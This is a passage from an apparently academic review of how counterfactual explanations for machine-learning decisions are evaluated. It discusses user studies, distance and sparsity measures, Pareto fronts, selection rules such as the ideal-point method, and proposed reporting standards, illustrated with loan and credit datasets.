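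Feasibility and trust were the strongest predictors of satisfaction. Feasibility meant the person could realistically make the changes, and trust meant believing that the changes would lead to the desired outcome. With the other ratings unchanged, one extra point on either was associated with about 0.36 extra points of satisfaction on a six-point scale. Completeness came third, with 0.17. Complexity was largely separate from the other qualities, so a more detailed explanation didn't necessarily satisfy people less.

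The high R² doesn't mean that a computer could predict satisfaction equally well. A person who dislikes an explanation may rate it low on every quality, and ratings for five of the seven qualities mostly rose and fell together. Domnich and colleagues also included some counterfactuals deliberately altered to widen the range of quality, which makes good and bad ones easier to tell apart.

Still, their result suggests a gap in the study by Liedeker and colleagues, whose seven measures don't include actionability, the computed property closest to feasibility. Validity couldn't explain differences in the ratings either, because Liedeker and colleagues sampled from counterfactuals that had already changed the model's decision. They therefore didn't test the computed properties closest to what people seem to value most. Actionability would have made little sense for the mushrooms anyway, because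 nobody can change a mushroom's smell.

People may also prefer less sparse explanations. Keane and colleagues describe experiments by Förster and colleagues in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much higher than those with one.

### Whose distance?

In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues asked people to imagine that a bank had refused them a loan and to choose between two counterfactuals. In a pilot with 20 people, one option was always closer by range-scaled L1 distance, while the other was closer once the researchers had weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change.

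Choudhury and colleagues showed people only pairs of counterfactuals on which plain distance and the researchers' own weighted distance disagreed. People chose the counterfactual that was closer by plain distance 63.81% of the time, and the sparser one about 69% of the time. The researchers conclude that neither proximity nor sparsity captures preferences well enough. But plain proximity did better than the 50% expected from random choice, and clearly better than the weighted distance. Because of how the pairs were selected, the 63.81% doesn't measure how often people prefer the closer of two ordinary counterfactuals.

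The participants' reasons show why the weights failed. One would rather move from a private employer to a government job than borrow less, but the weights implied the opposite preference. In a second study, Choudhury and colleagues therefore learned a separate set of weights for each of 41 people from 25 choices. In a later session, each person chose between the counterfactual closer by their own weights and the one closer by plain proximity. They chose the personally weighted one 80.2% of the time.

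Both options minimised a range-scaled L1 distance, and only the weights differed. This supports asking the applicant how hard a change would be for her, and suggests that much of the problem with proximity comes from the weights.

But weights can't represent absolute limits. One participant ruled out any credit score above 780, and another any income increase of more than 20%. Choudhury and colleagues therefore propose discarding options that exceed a person's limits before choosing the closest of the rest. This rule matched 27 of 32 choices, although those choices came from the same study the rule was based on. People chose exact figures such as $5,257.29 about as often as rounded ones.

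A larger study gives less support to proximity. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, surveyed 362 people about plans for reversing a decision. People's acceptance of a plan didn't correlate with its distance. Their willingness to act on it was highest at the smallest distance and otherwise constant. If so, a very small change has an advantage, but among larger changes, a benchmark that ranks a distance of 2 above a distance of 3 is using a difference that people don't care about.

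Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, instead summarise this study as finding a moderate correlation between distance and willingness to act. The difference matters because they use the study to test whether language models could stand in for human raters. All 14 models they tested expressed less willingness to follow more distant plans, with rank correlations between closeness and willingness of 0.15 to 0.76. Kenny and colleagues count a high correlation as agreement with people. But if people's willingness is mostly constant, a model with a correlation of 0.76 is too sensitive to distance, and replacing people with it would make proximity look like a better measure than it is. However, they recommend such models only as a complement to user studies.

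### Liking an explanation and learning from it

People can learn different amounts from explanations that they rate equally. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested this with a game in which people fed a pack of imaginary aliens with five kinds of plant. The pack grew or shrank depending on how good the mixture was. The game had 12 rounds, and after every two it showed players choices that would have worked better. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, and the other saw what Kuhl and colleagues call plausible counterfactuals, which were taken from the training data.

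Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible counterfactuals to help more, but the group that saw the closest ones ended up with larger packs. The difference was significant only in the last two rounds, not when averaged over all rounds. They had also excluded more people for careless play or answers from the plausible group (16 of 50) than from the other (10 of 50). The result is reasonable but not strong evidence that close counterfactuals help people learn.

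The two groups gave similar answers when asked how helpful the explanations were, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have shown the difference in performance.

The players who fed the aliens best were also no better at saying what they had learned. When Kuhl and colleagues asked which plants mattered, the plausible group was right about 3.2 of the five on average, and the closest group about 2.9. The difference wasn't significant, but only the plausible group did significantly better than guessing.

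The game can't show that plausibility is unimportant for a loan applicant. Players had no prior idea what aliens eat, so no mixture could seem unrealistic to them. Kuhl and colleagues also trained their model on a small sample from a dataset of every possible mixture. An "implausible" mixture was one missing from that sample, and the aliens could still eat it, whereas almost no loan applicant could reach an income of $10 million.

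Other experiments also found that explanations can affect satisfaction and understanding differently. Domnich and colleagues describe one by Van der Waa and colleagues, in which counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust but didn't significantly improve people's predictions compared with simpler explanations. In another, by Wang and Yin, counterfactuals improved predictions without reliably increasing trust. The gain in understanding can also be small. Kenny and colleagues describe an experiment in which Warren and colleagues taught people to make predictions about blood alcohol content and then tested them on new cases. People who had seen counterfactuals were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for those given causal explanations and 59.0% for the control group.

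### Advice that people follow and that works

An applicant who likes and understands an explanation may still not get the loan. Kenny and colleagues propose scoring advice by two things together, whether people follow it and how much they benefit if they do:

score = average of (follows × benefit)

Here "follows" is 1 if the person takes the advice and 0 if not. Suppose 80% of applicants follow one piece of advice and half of those get the loan, while 50% follow another and 90% of those get the loan. The first works for 40% of all applicants and the second for 45%, although fewer people follow the second.

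In Kostrzewa and Zięba's HELOC experiment, close counterfactuals stayed valid after only about half of the changes to the model, while RobX's more distant ones stayed valid after all of them. If a bank changes its model in a similar way before applicants reapply, the closer advice leads to more loans only if people are nearly twice as likely to follow it. Tominaga and colleagues' results suggest this is doubtful unless the closer advice requires only a very small change.

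Measuring actual success is much harder than collecting ratings. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) points out that a realistic test needs people who feel a machine has treated them unfairly in a decision about their own lives. The loan studies above used imagined refusals, and people may not do what they say they would. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) offers a questionnaire whose ratings agreed with the judgements of a separate group of participants. This agreement makes the questionnaire more credible as a measure of how actionable advice seems, but it doesn't show whether anyone acts on the advice.

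### An explanation can please people and mislead them

Human ratings may be the wrong standard, because an explanation is supposed to describe the model and people may prefer an inaccurate description. In a study by Zemla and colleagues, cited by Domnich and colleagues, people preferred explanations of everyday events that listed several causes, even when the added causes weren't factual. Keane and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a model more when its explanations avoided sensitive features such as race and gender. A bank with a biased model could therefore raise its satisfaction scores by leaving gender out of its explanations.

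This is a good reason not to optimise explanations for satisfaction, but it doesn't justify the computed measures. Proximity and sparsity don't measure whether an explanation is correct either. A valid counterfactual would change the model's decision whether the change to the input is small or large. The usual reason for preferring small changes is that people can understand them or carry them out more easily. If people neither understand such explanations better nor act on them more often, the measures lose much of their justification.

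The objection also applies less to tests of understanding than to satisfaction surveys. In these tests, people predict the model's decisions on new cases, so their beliefs about the model can be checked against what it does. An explanation that hides the role of gender might satisfy its readers, but they would then make wrong predictions about applicants who differ only in gender, if the test includes such applicants.

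## Choosing when the measures disagree

No measure follows people's preferences closely enough to decide between the others when they conflict. So a bank with several valid counterfactuals for the same applicant has to decide how to handle their conflicting scores. It can add the scores up, show the applicant every counterfactual that no other clearly beats, use a fixed rule to pick one, or decide what the explanation is for and ignore the measures that don't matter for that purpose.

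### Adding up the scores

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Optimisation methods usually do this in their loss, but a weighted sum can also choose between finished counterfactuals. The ensemble by Guidotti and Ruggieri collects candidates from several simple methods and returns the set of at most k counterfactuals that maximises

(number of candidates close to at least one member of the set) − λ × (total distance from x to the members)

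The first part rewards diversity, because neighbours shared by two members count only once. The weight λ sets how many extra neighbours justify one more unit of distance, and the bank cannot determine the right value from anything about the loan applicant.

Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, consider such weights largely arbitrary. They doubt that anyone could justify 0.8 and 0.2 over, say, 0.67 and 0.33.

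Some good compromises never get the lowest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose the applicant has three options. The table gives each option's distance and its risk (the share of its neighbours that the model refuses), both scaled so that 0 is the best available and 1 the worst. Distance has weight w and risk has weight 1 − w, and the option with the lowest total is chosen.

| Option | Distance | Risk | Total |
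|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| R | 1 | 0 | w |

At least one of w and 1 − w is always 0.5 or less, so P or R always beats Q. But an applicant might well prefer Q, the only option that isn't the worst on either criterion.

### Showing the applicant the Pareto front

The bank can instead keep the scores separate and show the applicant the Pareto front, the candidates that no other candidate dominates.

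MOC, which Dandl and colleagues proposed in 2020, searches for such a front directly. It has four goals: a model output close to the target, a small distance from x, few changed features, and closeness to the training data. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024) describes how MOC scores these separately instead of combining them into one number. *counterfactuals* (2023), a software package for the R language, explains the search. MOC repeatedly recombines and mutates a population of candidates. It favours candidates that no other candidate dominates, and among those, ones that differ from the rest in both their scores and their features. At the end it returns every distinct non-dominated candidate from all the generations. The user can weigh the goals after seeing these candidates.

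A Pareto front can include options that nobody wants. The applicant's unaltered profile has a distance of 0 and no changed features, which no other candidate can match, so it belongs on the front even though the model rejects it. Doyle-Finch and Freitas point out more generally that a Pareto front gives no criterion priority, even one that matters far more than the others. Discarding invalid candidates first solves the problem for validity, but the closest valid candidate will still be on the front even if it is an adversarial example.

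Fronts also grow quickly with the number of criteria, because each new criterion gives a losing candidate another chance to be best at something. If 59 candidates have scores that are unrelated across criteria, the front has the following average sizes.

| Number of criteria | Candidates on the front |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 5 |
| 3 | about 12 |
| 5 | about 31 |
| 7 | about 47 |

With seven measures, the front would therefore rule out only about a fifth of the candidates. The front is smaller when the measures tend to agree and larger when they conflict.

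Stępka and colleagues report that methods like MOC return tens to hundreds of counterfactuals, and argue that people choose badly from so many. They cite experiments on choice overload, including Iyengar and Lepper's work on everyday choices such as which jam to buy. An applicant has more at stake than a shopper and may be willing to read a longer list, but is unlikely to read one with hundreds of counterfactuals.

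Methods are also harder to compare when each returns a front. *P²CE* uses the hypervolume, which is the volume between the front and the worst performance found, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rival method, MAPOCAM, had the larger hypervolume, as expected, because it guarantees Pareto-optimal results. But MAPOCAM was worse at avoiding outliers, and in one test it took 100 seconds, while P²CE took less than one. The hypervolume covered only the average change, the largest change and the number of changes, so implausible counterfactuals did not lower MAPOCAM's score.

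### Letting a rule pick one

Stępka and colleagues want to spare the user this choice with an ensemble that pools the counterfactuals from nine methods and reduces them to one. They demonstrate it on a 24-year-old man from the Adult dataset.

| Step | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Run the nine methods | 82 |
| Discard those that don't change the model's decision | 77 |
| Discard those that change race, sex or native country | 59 |
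| Keep the Pareto front for distance, plausibility and neighbour share | 13 |
| Pick the candidate nearest to the ideal point | 1 |

The ideal point is an imaginary counterfactual that combines the best score on each criterion. In this example, it has a distance of 0.04, a plausibility score of 0.11 (lower is better) and a neighbour share of 1. No candidate has all three. The rule scales each criterion from 0 to 1 and picks the candidate closest to the ideal point in Euclidean distance.

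The winner is the counterfactual mentioned earlier that changes only the man's capital gains, and whose printed plausibility and neighbour share seem to be swapped. The selection rule makes a swap almost certain, because a candidate with the printed neighbour share of 0.11 would be very far from the ideal share of 1 and unlikely to win. (The paper also says that the change moves the man from the higher income class to the lower one. This is probably the wrong way round too, since profits from investments raise a person's income.)

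The ensemble counts this advice as actionable because it doesn't change race, sex or native country. But a 24-year-old who works 30 hours a week can't simply decide to make $17,327 from investments.

### Why "no preferences" means equal weights

Stępka and colleagues recommend the ideal point method partly because the user doesn't have to state any preferences. They tested three ways of measuring the distance to the ideal point and chose the Manhattan version, which adds up the gaps on the three criteria, to represent their approach. Let p, q and r be a candidate's scaled scores for distance, plausibility and risk, with lower values better for all three, and let p\*, q\* and r\* be the best values available. No candidate is better than the ideal point on any criterion, so every gap is zero or positive, and the Manhattan distance is

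(p − p\*) + (q − q\*) + (r − r\*) = (p + q + r) − (p\* + q\* + r\*)

The second bracket is the same for every candidate, so the candidate nearest to the ideal point is the one with the smallest p + q + r. This is a weighted sum with equal weights, as Stępka and colleagues acknowledge. The Pareto step is therefore unnecessary as long as the scaling stays the same, because a dominated candidate always has a larger sum than the one that dominates it.

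Equal weights are still a preference. They treat the full range of distances as being as important as the full range of neighbour shares, so the result depends on those ranges. The following invented example has two criteria, each scaled using the best and worst values among the candidates.

| Option | Distance | Neighbour share | Sum without N | Sum with N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
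| L | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| M | 3 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| N | 11 | 1.0 | – | 1.00 |

Without N, the applicant would get L. If one more method adds N to the pool, she gets M, although N is far from being chosen. N widens the range of distances, so one unit of distance now counts as much as 0.05 of neighbour share instead of 0.2. In one passage, Stępka and colleagues say they scale by the data set rather than by the pool. A few extreme cases in the data could then shift the weights for every applicant.

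The Euclidean version and the Chebyshev version, which uses only the largest gap, aren't equivalent to a weighted sum. Both would choose option Q from the earlier example. On the German credit data, switching from Manhattan to Chebyshev reduces the average distance from 3.83 to 2.90 and the number of changed features from 6.06 to 4.38, but it also lowers the neighbour share from 0.85 to 0.74. Choosing a version therefore expresses a preference, even though neither version requires anyone to enter one.

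### Does the ensemble do better?

Stępka and colleagues report that their ensemble has the best average rank over seven measures on all four data sets. The printed ranks don't follow from the printed scores, but when we recalculate the ranks, the Manhattan version of the ensemble still comes first on every data set against the nine methods and a random choice from the pool. On the German data, its average rank is 2.57, and DiCE is next with 4.14.

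However, the ensemble's design favours it on five of the seven measures. It selects counterfactuals on distance, plausibility and neighbour share, and discards any that aren't actionable. It also does well on coverage, because it needs only one of the nine methods to find a usable counterfactual. The other two measures are sparsity and instability (the distance between the counterfactuals of two similar applicants). The Manhattan version's ranks on these two, out of 11 (10 on FICO), are as follows.

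| Data | Sparsity | Instability | Average | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | second |
| Adult | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | joint second |
| COMPAS | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | first |
| FICO | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | joint first |

The ensemble still does well on these two measures, but it loses most of its lead. On the German data, it has the best instability score, 3.50, which means similar applicants get similar advice. But that advice changes 6.06 features on average, about three times as many as DiCE's 1.93.

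The methods that beat the ensemble on these two measures have low coverage. ActionableRecourse beats it on the German data but covers 23% of applicants there, and CEM beats it on Adult but covers 66%. An applicant who needs some answer would therefore be better off with the ensemble.

Instability also depends partly on distance. If two similar applicants both get counterfactuals close to themselves, those counterfactuals can't be far apart. This doesn't explain the German result, though, because five methods there had closer counterfactuals than the ensemble but were all less stable.

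The comparison with random choice is better evidence that the selection rule helps. Random choice from the same pool never beat the ensemble on any measure. On the German data, selection lowered instability from 4.61 to 3.50 but barely changed sparsity (6.28 to 6.06).

In a second test, Stępka and colleagues varied users' priorities by scoring every method on a weighted sum of distance, plausibility and neighbour share, using 136 combinations of weights. (They say the weights vary in steps of 1/16, but that would give 153 combinations. Steps of 1/15 give 136.) On the Adult dataset, the ensemble scored best under about 85% of the combinations and lost only where one criterion had most of the weight.

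Part of this result follows from the design. With equal weights and the same scaling, the Manhattan version picks the usable candidate with the best sum for each applicant. Another method can then beat it only with counterfactuals that the ensemble has discarded, or by producing counterfactuals only for the easier applicants. Something like this happened on FICO, where FACE won under many combinations although only 3% of applicants got an actionable counterfactual from it. The test adds information about how far the weights can move from equal before the ensemble loses, which on Adult is quite far.

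But winning under 85% of the weightings doesn't mean the ensemble is best for 85% of people. If most applicants care mainly about distance, the ensemble loses under the weightings that matter to them. The 136 combinations also give no weight to sparsity, so the test leaves out anyone who would prefer DiCE's two changes to the ensemble's longer list.

### Choosing by purpose

Depending on what an explanation is for, a criterion can become a strict requirement or stop applying. In the Adult example, the ensemble discarded 18 valid counterfactuals as non-actionable, 17 of which changed the man's race. This is sensible if the explanation is meant for the man, because he can't follow such advice. But Stępka and colleagues also mention a company that wants to check whether its recruitment model treats candidates differently when they differ only in a sensitive feature. The filter would discard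 the evidence that company needs.

The 17 discarded counterfactuals don't show that the model is biased, because many of them may have changed other features too. An auditor needs counterfactuals that change only race. She can produce these without a search by changing race and running the model again, so she doesn't need to rank them.

| Purpose | Discard first | Compare the rest by |
|---|---|---|
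| Getting the loan | changes the applicant can't make | her effort, and how likely the advice is to work |
| Correcting wrong data | changes to records she knows are right | how likely the remaining errors are |
| Checking for bias | changes to anything but the sensitive feature | nothing, since one valid case is evidence |
| Finding faults in the model | changes too slight to interpret | how clearly they show what the model relies on |

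Even when they share a purpose, researchers disagree about which counterfactuals to discard. On the German data, Stępka and colleagues forbid changes to only one feature, whether the applicant is a foreign worker. Guidotti and Ruggieri also forbid changes to six others, including age, sex and credit history. (They call these features "actionable", but the counts in their table show that they mean the opposite.) Advice to be ten years younger would count as actionable in the first study but not in the second. The ensemble's perfect actionability score on these data is therefore weak evidence that a real applicant could follow its advice.

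*From Facts to Foils* (2025) describes a system that explains the behaviour of smart environments. The system first discards explanations that depend on things the user can't control, such as the weather. It then ranks the rest on four criteria with TOPSIS, a relative of the ideal point method that also accounts for how far each candidate is from the worst possible scores.

Doyle-Finch and Freitas put all the criteria in order of priority. Their method compares two candidates on the most important criterion and moves on to the next only if the difference is below a small tolerance, typically 0.01 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that people find it easier to order their priorities than to put numbers on them. In 15 combinations of data set and model type, their method was clearly better than MOC on validity, its first priority, and about as good on the other three criteria. However,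 they found no natural order for two of the four criteria and had to test both orders.

The tolerance can also make the winner depend on the order of the comparisons. Suppose effort comes first, with a tolerance of 0.05, and risk comes second.

| Option | Effort | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0.00 | 0.6 |
| V | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| W | 0.08 | 0.2 |

V beats U, because their efforts are close enough to tie and V has less risk. W beats V for the same reason. But U beats W, because their efforts differ by 0.08, which is too large to tie. A program that compares U with V first and then compares the winner with W returns W, while one that starts with V and W returns U.

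Strict requirements and a Pareto front work better together than either does alone. If the applicant's purpose leaves only two criteria, such as effort and risk, 59 candidates with unrelated scores would give a front of about five. The bank could show her the whole front, as Stefanowski suggests for small fronts. Stępka and colleagues object that non-experts find scores such as neighbour share hard to interpret. But she could compare the changes themselves, such as earning $3,000 more or shortening the loan by six months, if the bank also told her in plain words how safe each option is.

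If the front is still too long, the bank could learn her priorities from a few choices she makes. Choudhury and colleagues report that weights learned this way predicted which counterfactual a person would prefer with 84.37% accuracy. This takes more of her time than the ideal point method, but the weights reflect her own priorities.

The bank shouldn't be the only one to decide the purpose of the explanation, since it could use the applicant's wish for a loan as a reason to hide every counterfactual that mentions gender. If she wants both practical advice and evidence of unfair treatment, she needs two explanations, because no single ranking serves both purposes.

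### Proposed standards

Keane and colleagues propose four measures that every paper should report:

- proximity, by both L1 and L2 distance until user tests show which is better
- sparsity, as the number of counterfactuals with one, two, three, four and five changes, because an average can hide a mixture of very short and very long explanations
- coverage, counting only "good" counterfactuals, together with a measure of how many are outliers
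- relative distance, which divides the average distance of a method's counterfactuals by the average distance between real cases and their nearest real neighbours in another class

Relative distance is useful because a value below 1 means that the method finds closer counterfactuals than the data already contain. It also makes results from different data sets somewhat easier to compare.

A shared list would make selective reporting harder, but this one favours small changes. Proximity, sparsity and relative distance all reward them, and so does coverage if a "good" counterfactual is one with at most three changes. On the German data, DiCE produces closer and sparser counterfactuals than the ensemble of Stępka and colleagues, so it would probably win on all four measures, leaving aside the check for outliers. The ensemble wins on the seven measures that Stępka and colleagues chose, so the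 choice of standard would decide which method looks better.

Keane and colleagues concede that they have no measure of actionability, because researchers would first have to agree on a list of unchangeable features for each data set. Researchers' lists for the German data differ widely.

Dembinsky and colleagues offer a procedure for choosing measures rather than a fixed list. The evaluator identifies the type of explanation, decides which qualities matter most for the goal, and then picks several complementary measures from a catalogue of 41 groups. They also recommend comparing the results with naive or random baselines. This is good advice, because the random baseline provided some of the best evidence about the ensemble.

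When in doubt, Dembinsky and colleagues consider fidelity the most important quality for trust. This advice helps less with counterfactuals, because the obvious fidelity measure for them is validity, on which competent methods tie. They also did no experiments on when measures contradict each other, and they leave open what score is good enough and how to combine several scores. Their framework organises the measures well but doesn't resolve disagreements between them.

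Stefanowski still considered a unified evaluation framework to be missing in 2026. Until there is one, a fair report should at least allow readers with other priorities to redo the comparison. It would contain:

- the purpose of the explanations and the measures that matter for it, chosen before the experiments
- the loss, the selection rule and any tuning, so that readers can see which measures are held out
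- the formula and scaling of every measure, and the list of features that must not change
- the software version and settings
- coverage, and scores for the inputs on which all the compared methods succeeded
- separate results for each data set, with a nearest-neighbour lookup and a random choice as baselines
- the counterfactuals themselves

The last item may be the most useful, because it lets anyone calculate a measure that a paper left out. Stępka and colleagues come close to providing it. They published their code, and their online appendix lists all 82 candidates from the Adult example, so a reader could recalculate the winner's scores and check whether the two printed values were swapped.
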